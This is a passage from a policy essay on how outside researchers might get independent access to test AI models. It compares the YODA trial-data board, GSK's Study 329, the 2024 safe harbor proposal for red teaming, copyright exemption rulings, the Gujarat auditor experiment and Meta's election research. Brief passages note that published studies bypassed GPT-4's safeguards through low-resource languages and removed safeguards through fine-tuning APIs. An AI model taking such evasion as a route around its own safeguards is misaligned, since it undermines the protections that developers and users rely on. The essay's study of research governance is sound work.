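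The researcher's institution signs a contract with Yale, which grants access for a year at a time. Researchers may not try to identify patients, or use the data for a lawsuit or commercial purposes. They must make their results public and send any manuscript to YODA before publication. They must also tell the company about notable safety results, because manufacturers have a legal duty to report these to regulators.

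By August 2018 YODA had received 100 requests for Johnson & Johnson's data. It had approved 90 and rejected none. Two were awaiting revision and eight had lapsed, usually because the data or software didn't suit the project. Reviewers had asked for revisions to 36. Twenty-four of the 100 requests were for validating earlier studies, which is probably the use a company fears most. Of the 82 projects with access to the data, only 11 had led to a publication, and researchers had abandoned 19 because they were too busy or lacked the statistical skill to use the secure platform.

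By January 2025, YODA's totals had grown to 431 approved proposals and 157 publications, according to Clinical Leader's *A Decade Of Data Sharing* (2025). Johnson & Johnson's *Ten years of YODA* gives slightly different figures for November 2024, with 433 approvals and 154 publications. Joseph Ross, who co-directs YODA, told Clinical Leader that many early users had treated the data as an extra project and often failed to finish. YODA now checks every year whether researchers are still working on their projects. It lists over 500 trials and also handles data from universities and government funders, according to the Yale School of Public Health's *Yale University Open Data Access (YODA)*.

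An independent board is meant to stop a company from refusing researchers for bad reasons. By that measure, 90 approvals and no rejections is a good record, even if it might make the board look like a rubber stamp. The record is weaker evidence that a board can stand up to a company, because Ross and colleagues don't describe Johnson & Johnson fighting any request. Their account also isn't neutral, because employees of Johnson & Johnson and Medtronic helped write it.

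The agreement with the company also limits which data YODA can offer. Of the 207 trials researchers had asked about by August 2018, 83 weren't available. The most common reasons were that the trial was unfinished or recent, or was of a type the agreement didn't cover. YODA was willing to consider special cases, but only one researcher had sent the short summary it asked for. An AI board with similar powers might let a critic study a chatbot but have no say over access to the version without safeguards.

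Johnson & Johnson includes old trials and generally prepares the data only when somebody asks, an approach that would suit retired AI models well. By 2018, researchers had requested 68% of the trials on YODA's list, compared with about 15% on platforms that prepared everything in advance, although YODA's list grew partly in response to requests, which inflates its percentage. A developer could similarly publish a list of the retired models whose weights it keeps, and set one up for research only after a board had approved a project.

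### Outside critics and Study 329

GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), another drug company, gave trial data to some of its critics, who then overturned the published result. In Study 329, SmithKline Beecham, now GSK, had tested the antidepressant paroxetine (Paxil) on 275 young people with depression. The 2001 paper on the trial implied that the drug was safe and effective for them. *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors* reports, based on documents released in a legal case, that a medical communications company ghostwrote the paper and that the data were manipulated to make a failed trial look like a success. In 2004 New York's attorney general sued GSK for consumer fraud, alleging that it had suppressed and misreported trial data.

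A team of outside critics later set out to reanalyze the study. GSK agreed to give them the data, but through a remote desktop interface. Writing for the team in *Inadequacy of remote desktop interface for independent reanalysis of data*, Jureidini and Nardo (2014) complained that the interface was not good enough. GSK's chief medical officer, Shannon (2014), replied in *GlaxoSmithKline on its remote desktop interface for independent reanalysis* that the company had launched the system in May 2013 to give researchers greater access, and that he was sorry the team had had difficulty.

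According to *Sharing Individual Participant Data (IPD)*, the critics saw the original case report forms, the detailed records of individual patients, for only 34% of the participants. Those forms were enough to show that the original analysts had miscategorized some side effects. For example, the analysts had labeled some events "mood lability" that the critics considered suicidality, which is much more serious. In their reanalysis, which the BMJ published in 2015, the critics concluded that Study 329 had shown neither efficacy nor safety.

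A company that controls access can let in hostile critics, as GSK did, but GSK had already faced a fraud lawsuit over its trial data, and the correction appeared 14 years after the original paper. The critics also needed the rawest records, because part of the error came from how the side effects were sorted before they were counted. Anyone who received only the sorted data would probably have repeated the mistake. Similarly, a researcher who gets a developer's test scores but not the conversations behind them can't check whether the developer's staff scored those conversations properly.

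An independent board wouldn't automatically have given the critics better conditions. YODA's users complained that Johnson & Johnson's secure platform was hard to learn, and that programs sometimes closed and lost their work. They couldn't download the data, and had trouble combining it with data from elsewhere. YODA's ban on using data in lawsuits might also hinder a case like this one, in which a lawsuit helped expose what had happened.

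Study 329 is an extreme case. *Data sharing and reanalysis of randomized controlled trials* (2018) examined trials from two journals with strong data-sharing policies and found that most reanalyses largely reproduced the original results. But reanalysis was only possible when investigators shared their data, and those with something to hide may be less willing to share. *Re-analysis of clinical trial data can change conclusions, say researchers* (Conger, 2014), however, describes a Stanford study that found that reanalyses were rare, and that as many as a third of published trials could be reanalyzed in ways that changed how many patients, or which types, needed treatment. An AI board should probably expect most of the researchers it admits to confirm what the developer has said, and a few to find something badly wrong.

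### Expertise, capture and money

An independent board can ask the company for facts and still make the decision itself. YODA does this, which addresses the objection that outsiders don't understand the technology well enough to judge requests. One applicant wanted to know why patients had failed the screening for certain cancer trials. Johnson & Johnson checked the data and reported that some cases had no reason recorded. YODA told the applicant, who chose to go ahead anyway.

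Independent review would be harder with AI. Reviewers can judge a proposal's merit without knowing who wrote it, but somebody has to run security checks on the people who will handle a model's internals. Kalkar and colleagues would give that job to the oversight body or a trusted contractor. A board would also need members who could recognize a dangerous request in biology or cybersecurity. Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge that the pool of qualified evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with developers' staff and contractors.

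A board might also be too slow. YODA took a median of 15 days just to answer an inquiry about whether a trial was available. That compares well with OpenAI's quarterly reviews of credit applications, but it would be useless to someone with a week to test a model before its release. A board could vet some groups in advance so they could start as soon as a model was ready.

Companies are not the only ones that can capture a board. A government might fill one with loyalists, or members who share one view of AI risk might reject everybody else's questions. The usual protections are fixed terms, disclosure of conflicts and rules that keep members out of decisions in which they have a stake. Publishing the reasons for each decision, as YODA does, may protect better, because it lets rejected applicants and journalists look for patterns in the decisions. But a captured board could be worse than a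 biased company, since it might shut a researcher out of every developer's models. Several boards would limit that damage, but if companies could choose among them, they could shop for a friendly one, as banks shopped for ratings. Somebody other than the companies would have to assign the cases, as the fund administrator does in the design by Kalkar and colleagues.

A board's funding can also affect its independence. As of 2018, companies paid the entire cost of YODA, but its reviewers hadn't turned down any requests, which suggests that the funding hadn't made them timid. Still, an organization that relies on voluntary payments risks losing them. Meta funds its Oversight Board, which hears users' appeals about the company's content decisions, through an irrevocable trust that initially received $130 million. Board members have contracts with the trust, and nobody can end one without the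 trustees' consent. This protects individual members from Meta's displeasure, but Kalkar and colleagues point out that the board still depends on Meta to keep the trust funded. The PCAOB is in a stronger position because US law requires companies to pay its fees, and those that don't can face legal action.

Even a board with secure funding would depend on the developer for access to the model. Johnson & Johnson has supplied data for more than a decade under a voluntary agreement. But Medtronic, the medical device maker that was YODA's first partner, stopped offering its data in 2015, after about a year and a half without a request. A developer facing a damaging study would have a much stronger motive to withdraw than Medtronic had. A board meant to admit critics therefore needs a contract that the developer can't easily leave, or a law that requires cooperation.

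## The 2024 call to protect researchers who have no permission

Anyone with an ordinary account can test a widely used chatbot without a board's approval or an invitation. But the developer's terms may forbid the test, and the developer can close the account. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter calling for a safe harbor for this kind of work, according to the Federation of American Scientists, a science policy organization.

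The letter came with a 23-author paper, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, in which Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) asked AI companies for two voluntary commitments. A company offering a legal safe harbor would promise not to sue people for good-faith research, and one offering a technical safe harbor would promise not to suspend their accounts for it. Two of the paper's authors, Percy Liang and Rishi Bommasani, had helped propose the Stanford review board in 2022. The new proposal would require much less of companies than the board would have, and eight of its authors called it a minimum in a Knight First Amendment Institute blog post of the same title.

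### Rules against testing, and what happened to people who broke them

The terms of service for popular models, including those of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, prohibited many tests a safety researcher would want to run, such as jailbreaking the models or getting them to produce hate speech or misinformation. Companies wrote these rules to stop malicious users, but a researcher has to ask a model for racist propaganda to find out whether it will write it.

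Longpre and colleagues knew of accounts that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended during public-interest research. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, did so most often. Longpre and colleagues withheld most of the details to protect the researchers' identities, so outsiders can't check those cases. They describe one case, that of Reid Southen, an artist and co-author of the paper, who had reported that Midjourney's system had a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney repeatedly suspended Southen's account without warning or explanation. It gave no refunds, so the cost soon reached hundreds of dollars, and its bans on credit cards and email addresses made it hard to open a new account.

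Some companies also used their terms to discourage research into copyright. Midjourney warned people that if they knowingly infringed someone's rights and cost the company money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You". Meta's Llama 2 license ended a user's access if the model's outputs became part of an intellectual property lawsuit.

The official alternative was to apply to a company's research program, but applicants without connections might never hear back. Longpre and colleagues reported "a strong impression" that knowing OpenAI employees improved a researcher's chances. They thought a backlog might be part of the problem, because the companies had assigned few staff to handle applications.

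All of these accounts of researchers' experiences come from informal discussions among the authors and their colleagues. Longpre and colleagues don't say how many people had each experience, and they acknowledge that the sample is skewed. It includes only people who went ahead with safety research, not those the rules scared off, so it could understate the problem. It could also overstate the problem, since people with a grievance are more likely to join a campaign. The impression of favoritism is especially hard to test because researchers who know OpenAI's staff may also write better proposals, and only the company has the records that could distinguish these explanations.

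The rules didn't stop all research. Longpre and colleagues cite dozens of published studies that found flaws in released models. One showed that people could get around GPT-4's safeguards by writing in languages that have little text online. Others removed safeguards by fine-tuning models through the companies' own APIs. Longpre and colleagues also concede that OpenAI often enforced its rules loosely.

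But the threat of suspension may still have influenced what researchers studied and how they shared their results. According to Longpre and colleagues, researchers had a reason to choose milder attacks, or to test text when images would have been more revealing. Some might show their results only to personal contacts. Much of the work also concentrated on Llama 2, which researchers could download and test on their own computers without risking suspension.

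The paper compares the policies of seven companies as of early 2024. All seven published a list of forbidden uses, but they differed in what they told users about enforcement and in what protection they offered researchers.

| Company | Protection for research | Explains how it enforces its rules | Gives users reasons | Offers an appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Security research and some research on model safety | Yes | No | Partly |
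| Anthropic | Security research, at the company's sole discretion | Yes | No | No |
| Meta | Security and privacy flaws, at the company's sole discretion | No | No | No |
| Cohere | Permission to attack the model if the user reports harmful outputs, with no explicit legal promise | No | No | No |
| Google | None | No | Partly | No |
| Inflection | None | No | Partly | Partly |
| Midjourney | None | No | No | Partly |

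Security research here means looking for traditional flaws, such as a way into somebody else's account. A researcher who showed that a chatbot discriminated against some users or gave dangerous advice usually had no protection.

### The legal safe harbor

Researchers worried most about two US laws. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets a company sue someone who uses its computers without authorization or goes beyond what it authorized, and security researchers had already faced claims under it. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) lets a company sue someone who gets past a technical lock on copyrighted work, which can include software. When The New York Times tested ChatGPT and used the results in its copyright lawsuit, OpenAI argued that the newspaper had hacked its product.

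Under the proposal, a company would publish rules of engagement, much as many already do for people who look for security flaws. Researchers would test only the systems those rules covered and would avoid harming users. If they came across other people's private data, they would stop, report it and delete their copies. They would tell the company promptly about any flaw and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

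In return, the company would treat the research as authorized, set aside any of its terms that prohibited the work, and make no claim under section 1201. If someone else sued the researcher, the company would make it known that the research was done in good faith. It wouldn't promise to pay the researcher's legal costs. The paper's original summary used the term "indemnifying" research, which would normally mean covering such costs. *Position* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024), the conference version from July, dropped the word.

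Researchers do not have to apply for this protection. In a dispute, a court looks at what the researcher did. Longpre and colleagues took this idea from a 2022 proposal for research on social media, which based protection on the conditions of access rather than on who was asking for it. A hostile critic would have the same protection as a laboratory the company favors, provided both followed the rules. For research on public models, this avoids much of the dispute over whether developers or boards should choose the researchers, because nobody chooses them.

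The protection works only if someone other than the company can decide whether the researcher acted in good faith. In their existing promises to security researchers, Anthropic and Meta reserved "final and sole discretion" over that question. If a researcher followed every rule and found that a chatbot encourages self-harm, the company could still decide that the researcher had acted in bad faith and withdraw its protection, and it would be more tempted to do so if the result were embarrassing. A cautious researcher would have to plan as if the promise didn't exist, which is why Longpre and colleagues call an outside judgment of good faith the most important condition.

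### The technical safe harbor

A company can stop a project by suspending the researcher's account, which is quicker and cheaper than suing, and a promise not to sue doesn't prevent that. But a company that agrees not to suspend researchers has to know which users are researchers, and it can't wait for a court to decide. Longpre and colleagues suggest two ways to deal with this.

Under the paper's first proposal, outside bodies would approve researchers in advance. This could be tried through the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), a US program through which AI companies already donate credits to researchers. Each partner, such as a university or a nonprofit, would have its own key to the company's API. It would decide which of its researchers could use the key and be responsible for any misuse. Meta had already used the University of Michigan as an intermediary for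 research on its users' data.

The companies would keep some control over access, and Longpre and colleagues saw that the companies might pick a few friendly partners and leave out their critics. They therefore wanted NAIRR to help choose the partners, starting with international academic organizations and nonprofits such as EleutherAI. The authors had a stake in this, since most worked at universities and one at EleutherAI, the kinds of organizations that would gain power over access.

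In the second approach, researchers keep their ordinary accounts and can appeal to someone independent if the company suspends them. An appendix to the paper outlines how this could work:

1. The researcher registers the project beforehand, giving an affiliation, a timeline and any forbidden topics it will involve.
2. If the company's systems flag the account, staff look for a registration. If there isn't one, they can suspend the account.
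3. If there is one, staff check whether the researcher belongs to a recognized institution, whether the violations match the plan, and whether the researcher has broken the rules on reporting flaws.
4. If the project passes but the company is still worried, it can suspend the account and explain why to the institution or the researcher's supervisor.
5. The researcher can appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer, with a fixed time limit of perhaps 30 days.

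Both approaches amount to a small independent board. The partners in the first decide which researchers get access, while the reviewer in the second decides whose access is restored. The second also requires agreement beforehand on which institutions qualify. Either board would have a much easier job than YODA, because it would rule on access to a product the public can already buy.

They would also bring back the question of who the researcher is, which the legal safe harbor was meant to avoid. Southen is the only person whose suspension the paper describes, and the only one of its authors listed without an institution. Southen and many journalists and hobbyists would fail the first check in step 3 unless a recognized organization agreed to sponsor them.

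Longpre and colleagues offer a weaker option for companies unwilling to share the decision. The company would publish its criteria, answer every application by a deadline and give its reasons. Outsiders could then more easily notice and protest unfair refusals, but the company would still make the decision, as it would under the responsible access policy that Kembery and Reed proposed later that year.

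### Could bad actors use it?

The legal safe harbor offers little protection to someone who asks a model for help with malware and falsely claims to be doing research. It covers only people who follow the law and the company's reporting rules, and who can show in court that they did. Someone who used or sold the malware would have no defense. Terms of service do little to deter criminals, but they may discourage researchers who depend on their accounts from studying the weaknesses that criminals exploit.

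The objection is stronger against the technical safe harbor, because a court's later judgment doesn't help if someone does serious damage before the company closes the account. Advance registration would stop most anonymous users from pretending to be researchers, though not a dishonest person at a recognized university. The company could also keep its filters running, since the commitments drafted in the paper concern penalties against accounts. It could then block a dangerous answer without banning the person who asked for it. But researchers often look for requests that the filters fail to block, and when they find one, the dangerous answer gets through.

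Models are also more dangerous now than in 2024. When a model is as good at finding software vulnerabilities as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, it seems reasonable for a company to suspend a suspicious account before investigating. That makes a fast, independent appeal more important, since honest researchers will be suspended by mistake more often. Longpre and colleagues thought the benefits of wider research would outweigh the risks of misuse, but acknowledged that others might disagree and that the question needed more evidence.

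### What a safe harbor can't provide

The proposal covers only released models, so it doesn't help anyone who wants to test a model before its release. It also doesn't help much with retired models, because researchers can't use an account to study a model that the company no longer offers.

A company's promise not to sue doesn't stop a prosecutor from bringing charges. In some places it may be a crime to make a model generate certain images, even to test its safeguards. Longpre and colleagues wanted governments to give clear guidance and, where appropriate, to protect responsible testing by law. The US Justice Department had announced a policy in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research, but the policy wasn't a statute and didn't clearly cover research on matters such as bias.

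The most important limit of a safe harbor is that it gives nobody deep access. Longpre and colleagues say that rigorous research often requires the scores behind a model's word choices, the version from before safety training, and a copy that doesn't change during the study. Without this access, researchers can struggle even to interpret a refusal. A filter may have caught the prompt, the model itself may have declined, or the website may have cut off the reply. These problems have different remedies but can look the same to a user. The paper describes its technical safe harbor as a precondition for wider access of every kind, so the safe harbor complements a board rather than replacing it.

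### The copyright exemption

Researchers also asked the US government to remove one of the legal threats. Every three years, the Copyright Office considers temporary exemptions from section 1201, and security researchers already had one. In 2023, Jonathan Weiss petitioned for another to cover research on bias in generative AI. HackerOne, a company that runs programs for reporting security flaws, and the Hacking Policy Council, an advocacy group, asked the office to include other harmful outputs. A group of academics, some of whom co-wrote the safe harbor paper, supported them.

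The Justice Department's computer crime section and Senator Mark Warner wrote to the office about the value of such research. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration favored an exemption, according to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*. Opponents included the organizations behind DVD and Blu-ray copy protection, which feared that an exemption could extend to disc players with AI in them. Opponents also argued that the obstacle to the research was the companies' terms of service, which the office had no power to change.

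In October 2024, the head of the office, Shira Perlmutter, largely accepted that last argument and recommended refusing the exemption. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) calls the research socially important and probably noninfringing, but finds that the researchers hadn't shown that section 1201 was stopping them. They had described three obstacles:

- **Accounts.** A researcher who opens a new account after a ban signs in with a valid password. Most district courts have held that using valid credentials doesn't count as getting past a lock, even if the user wasn't supposed to have them.
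- **Rate limits.** Researchers can stay within a limit by waiting longer between queries, which is closer to obeying the rule than breaking it.
- **Safeguards.** A lock opens for people who supply the right key, but an almost unlimited variety of prompts gets past a model's filters. One paper in the record found that OpenAI's filters missed 60% of phishing-related content even when nobody was trying to trick them.

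Perlmutter used the safe harbor paper as evidence against the request, quoting its statement that legal protection doesn't prevent account suspensions. Even with an exemption, the companies could have shut researchers out. The office's general counsel, Suzy Wilson, said the refusal wasn't a judgment on the policy behind the research, which "simply is not within the scope of 1201", according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024).

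The Copyright Office's reasons for refusing the exemption helped researchers somewhat. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* argues that a company would now find it harder to threaten someone under section 1201 merely for using jailbreak prompts. Harley Geiger, who co-wrote it, had testified for the Hacking Policy Council. The office's reasoning isn't an exemption, however. Researchers who break encryption for purposes other than security may still be liable under section 1201, and a company could still try to sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act or for breach of contract.

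The U.S. Copyright Office (2026) opened its next round of section 1201 rulemaking on June 9, 2026. Petitions for new exemptions were due by August 24, according to *The 2027 DMCA Section 1201 Rulemaking Is Underway* (2026), and the Office announced its proposed rule on October 28. Perlmutter had invited AI researchers to participate again if they could show that section 1201 itself obstructed their work. Showing this would be easier for someone who needed to break encryption on a device than for someone who typed prompts into a website.

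### Which companies have agreed

The proposal had its first success before publication, when OpenAI read an early draft in January 2024 and then extended its legal protection to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". Longpre and colleagues considered this the closest any company had come to a full legal safe harbor, though they couldn't tell exactly which activities it covered. The word "academic" could also exclude journalists or independent artists.

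In July 2023, leading developers pledged at the White House to encourage outsiders to find and report problems. Nearly a year later, the Federation of American Scientists wrote that few had kept the promise. Some developers paid people who found security flaws, but few offered concrete protection for safety research.

In February 2025, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* reported that no major developer had comprehensive protections for outside evaluation. This isn't strong evidence about 2025, because the comparison in the full brief came from the 2024 paper and covered models such as GPT-4 and Midjourney v6.

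People who find flaws also need a safe way to report them. A US law from 2015 broadly protects organizations from liability when they share information about cybersecurity threats. But it might not protect a university that warned other developers that a jailbreak or discriminatory pattern in one chatbot might also affect theirs, because many AI flaws aren't security problems. In late 2023, the Hacking Policy Council argued that the customs of security research should eventually apply to misaligned AI too. Companies would get time to fix a problem before researchers made it public, and wouldn't retaliate against the people who reported it. After the copyright decision, the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law reported that the Justice Department was exploring protection under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for people who disclose AI flaws.

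On January 20, 2026, HackerOne (2026) introduced the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, standard wording that any company could adopt. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, told CyberScoop that it built on the Justice Department's 2022 policy and on HackerOne's own safe harbor for security research. According to HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*, a company that adopts it treats good-faith AI research as authorized, sets aside any of its terms that would interfere with the research, and promises not to sue or report the researcher. The promise covers only systems the company owns or controls, and only research that people report to it while its program is active.

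This is close to the legal safe harbor that Longpre and colleagues had drafted, and it saves each company from writing its own. But it is still voluntary, and there is little evidence that the leading AI developers have accepted the harder part of the 2024 proposal, letting someone else review their suspensions. As of mid-2026, Anthropic's staff still decided who was exempt from its usage policy, and OpenAI still heard appeals against its own suspensions.

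## Does choosing the examiner change what is found? Evidence from other industries

Outsiders rarely learn what an AI company's examiners would have found had they been chosen differently, so the effect of the company's choice is hard to judge from AI alone. Companies in other industries have hired their own auditors for decades, and researchers ran a randomized experiment in one of those industries.

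### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, introduced yearly environmental audits for factories likely to pollute heavily. Each factory hired and paid a private firm, which visited in three seasons, measured pollutants in the air and wastewater, and reported to the factory and the state regulator. As safeguards, auditors needed relevant degrees and had to renew their certification every two years, and a firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row. The regulator could also decertify anyone who filed false reports.

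Regulators, auditors and factories all told Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues that the audit reports were unreliable (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but doing the work properly at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. At that price, many auditors can't have been taking all the measurements they reported.

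With the regulator's help, Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned about half of the 473 eligible plants around Ahmedabad and Surat to a new system for 2009 and 2010.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who picked the auditor | The plant | The research team, at random |
| Who paid | The plant | A central fund |
| Average fee | About 24,000 rupees | 45,000 rupees |
| Repeat measurements | None that auditors expected | Unannounced, for a random 20% of readings |
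| Pay for accuracy | None | In the second year, up to 52,500 rupees for the most accurate auditors and 35,000 for the least |

Engineering colleges took the repeat measurements at the same spots in the plant, usually within a couple of weeks of the audit. Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to plants under the old system, so Duflo and colleagues could compare the auditors' figures with independent ones in both groups.

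Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particulates, a common air pollutant, but the colleges found that 59% exceeded it. Auditors placed 73% of plants in a narrow band just below the limit, where a plant passes without looking suspiciously clean, but only 19% of the repeat readings fell there. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant complied.

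The new system reduced false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Auditors still reported 39% of particulate readings in the band just below the limit, whereas 14% of the repeat readings fell there.

Plants in the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants, mostly because their wastewater was cleaner. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this difference, and capping the most extreme readings shrinks it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The dirtiest plants made nearly all the improvement, while the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. This is probably because honest reports were likely to bring serious action from the regulator mainly when violations were extreme. The regulator threatened closure or cut off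 utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant was slightly over the limit, but in more than 70% where a reading was over ten times the limit.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new system, so the improvement didn't come from hiring better auditors. Capable auditors in Gujarat adjusted their findings to suit whoever was paying, whereas the developer in the invented example earlier picked weaker groups that honestly reported what they found.

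The experiment can't show whether it would have been enough to stop plants from picking their auditors, because it changed who chose the auditors, who paid them, how much they were paid and who checked their work, all at the same plants. The sample was too small to test each change separately. Auditors under the new system reported higher pollution from the first season, before accuracy affected their pay, so the accuracy bonus can't explain the whole increase. But reported pollution rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began, which suggests that it helped. Tentative evidence suggests that the repeat checks helped too. At plants under the old system, auditors reported more accurately if the colleges had recently rechecked one of their clients.

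An AI developer could therefore argue that it should keep choosing its evaluators as long as somebody checks their work. Duflo and colleagues think checks alone would be weak, since an auditor who wants more business would still gain from a reputation for leniency. They also think random assignment alone would fail if the fee didn't cover the cost of measuring. Both arguments are plausible, but they come from economic theory, and the experiment tested neither.

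### Auditors who believe their own reports

The Gujarat auditors must often have known they were misreporting, because they reported measurements they had never taken. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) argue in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* that honest professionals can be biased too. They wrote after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, two large American companies whose auditors had approved badly misleading accounts. In their view, most bias among auditors is unconscious and deliberate corruption is the exception. Their argument is therefore relevant to reputable evaluators, who might reasonably say that the Gujarat case has nothing to do with them.

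Moore and colleagues draw on psychological research showing that people with a stake in a conclusion look for evidence that supports it and are harder on evidence that doesn't. People are also readier to approve someone else's biased proposal than to make one themselves, which matters because an auditor's job is largely to approve the client's figures. The researchers describe how an auditor could become involved in fraud without ever deciding to commit it. In the first year, the auditor lets a borderline practice pass. In the second, the client goes slightly further, and objecting would mean admitting that the first decision was wrong. By the fourth year, the auditor is helping to hide what happened.

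If auditors' bias is unconscious, several popular remedies won't do much. Good character doesn't protect against it, and fines for fraud deter only people who know they are committing it. Disclosing a conflict of interest leaves readers to work out how much to discount the report, which people do badly even when they know an adviser is trying to influence them. Disclosure can even make advisers more willing to give biased advice, because they feel the other person has been warned. Outsiders should want an evaluator to publish its funding and terms of access, but its judgments may be no less biased as a result.

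Moore and colleagues would instead have a company hire an audit firm for a fixed period, perhaps five years, with no power to fire it during that time. A different firm would then take over. Auditors would not sell the company other services or take jobs there, and they would make their own assessments instead of approving the company's. A committee of the company's board would choose the firm, so the managers whose work was being audited would have no say. Moore and colleagues also mention a proposal to have insurers hire the auditors, since an insurer that had to pay for losses from false accounts would want to know whether the accounts were accurate.

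The Gujarat scheme already required rotation, one of these remedies, but false reporting was still widespread. A firm that had to leave one plant after three years still needed other plants to hire it, so it benefited from being known as lenient. Rotation probably helps more when the client doesn't choose the replacement.

The evidence for unconscious bias in real audits was thinner than the evidence from psychology. Moore and colleagues acknowledged that they had only indirect evidence that a client's power to hire and fire auditors made audits worse, and that studies of whether consulting fees biased auditors conflicted. Nelson, a critic, wanted more data before any reform. Bazerman, Moore and colleagues (2006) replied in *Reports of solving the conflicts of interest in auditing are highly exaggerated* that doing nothing was the greater risk. The Gujarat experiment later supplied much more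 direct evidence, though of a cruder kind of misconduct.

Unconscious bias may also be harder to correct than deliberate dishonesty. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) reports experiments in which people's judgments shifted toward the side they were affiliated with, even when they had clear incentives to be objective. Their private judgments matched their public ones, which suggests that they believed what they said. A bonus for accuracy gives auditors a reason to stop lying, but no reason to change judgments they already believe are accurate.

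### Meta's research on the 2020 election

The closest case in the technology industry began in 2020, when Meta, then called Facebook, started working with outside academics to study how Facebook and Instagram affected people during the US presidential election. The researchers were honest, and the company had promised not to interfere.

Two professors, rather than Meta, chose most of the academics. The founders of Social Science One, which sets up research partnerships between companies and universities, recommended the two, Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *Annenberg Faculty and Alumni Lead Efforts To Understand How Facebook and Instagram Impact Democratic Processes*. Stroud and Tucker invited fellow members of the organization, and nearly all of them accepted. Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*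 reports that they chose 15 other researchers in total.

The project also had its own observer, Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. He watched more than 500 hours of meetings and could read emails, drafts and the project's governing documents. In an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, Wagner said that drawing researchers from Social Science One was efficient, but that one could argue Meta had already vetted them. He also said that some of the team were longtime critics of the company, which suggests that selecting researchers from a narrow group doesn't always exclude critics.

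Once given access, the academics had considerable freedom. They took no money from Meta, made the final decisions on methods and interpretation, and always supplied the lead author. Courthouse News reported that Meta had no right to approve the papers before publication. However, 12 Meta employees co-authored the feed study described below.

Meta kept control of much else. It paid for the research and could block work on privacy or legal grounds. It also held the raw data, so the academics had to check code and watch Meta's researchers run analyses on a shared screen. The academics could switch people to a chronological feed or have them deactivate their accounts, but Meta wouldn't let them design new features to test.

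Former employees told Wagner that Meta's researchers answered precise questions truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer anything. One team asked for data on who followed whom, and Meta refused. After a journal had accepted the team's paper, a Meta researcher remarked that they could have used a different kind of network data, which another team had. Wagner couldn't tell whether this was evasion or a misunderstanding.

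Meta also influenced which results came out first. Its researchers suggested starting with the experiments, which they privately expected to show the smallest effects. The experiments were also the quickest to analyze, so the academics had good reason to agree. The first four papers, published in July 2023, led to headlines suggesting that Facebook wasn't to blame for political polarization. Nick Clegg, a senior Meta executive, made claims about the papers that Wagner thought went beyond the evidence.

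Wagner judged the research rigorous and trustworthy, but called the arrangement "independence by permission" and said it shouldn't be a model for later projects.

A year later, critics found a problem that the academics' freedom hadn't prevented. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) had compared Facebook's usual algorithmic feed with a chronological one that showed the newest posts first. The experiment ran from September 24 to December 23, 2020. The share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% smaller in the usual feed than in the chronological one, which made the algorithm look good.

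But the paper didn't report that Meta had made 63 emergency changes to the usual feed around the election, some of them to reduce the spread of false claims about voter fraud. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) used a separate Meta dataset and found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% during a period that overlapped with the experiment. Much of the algorithm's apparent advantage may therefore have been temporary. Bagchi and colleagues couldn't say exactly how much, because the two studies defined untrustworthy content differently and their dates didn't match perfectly. *Science* published an editorial alongside their letter to give the original paper a more prominent caveat, according to Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*.

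This doesn't show that Meta changed the feed to influence the study, and the tense election gave it an obvious reason to act. Guess and colleagues had warned that a different ranking system might have given different results. Still, although the academics had registered their plans in advance, Meta had no duty to register changes to the feed. Bagchi and colleagues point out that a company aware of a study could change its system to look better, and outsiders might never find out.

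The argument continued in another journal. In *Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work*, two of the project's academics, González-Bailón and Lazer (2025), agreed that companies have too much power over data access but rejected the charge that the project had let Meta control how researchers coded their variables. *Reply to González-Bailón et al* answers that Meta's control over collecting and curating the data was itself a problem, and that none of the original papers explicitly mentioned the emergency changes. Both sides could be right, since researchers can make every analytical decision themselves and still not know that the company has altered what they are measuring.

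An independent board might have chosen a different team, but that team would have had the same problem unless it could make Meta disclose its changes. The Meta case is therefore better evidence about what researchers should be allowed to see than about who should choose them. There was also no team chosen another way for comparison.

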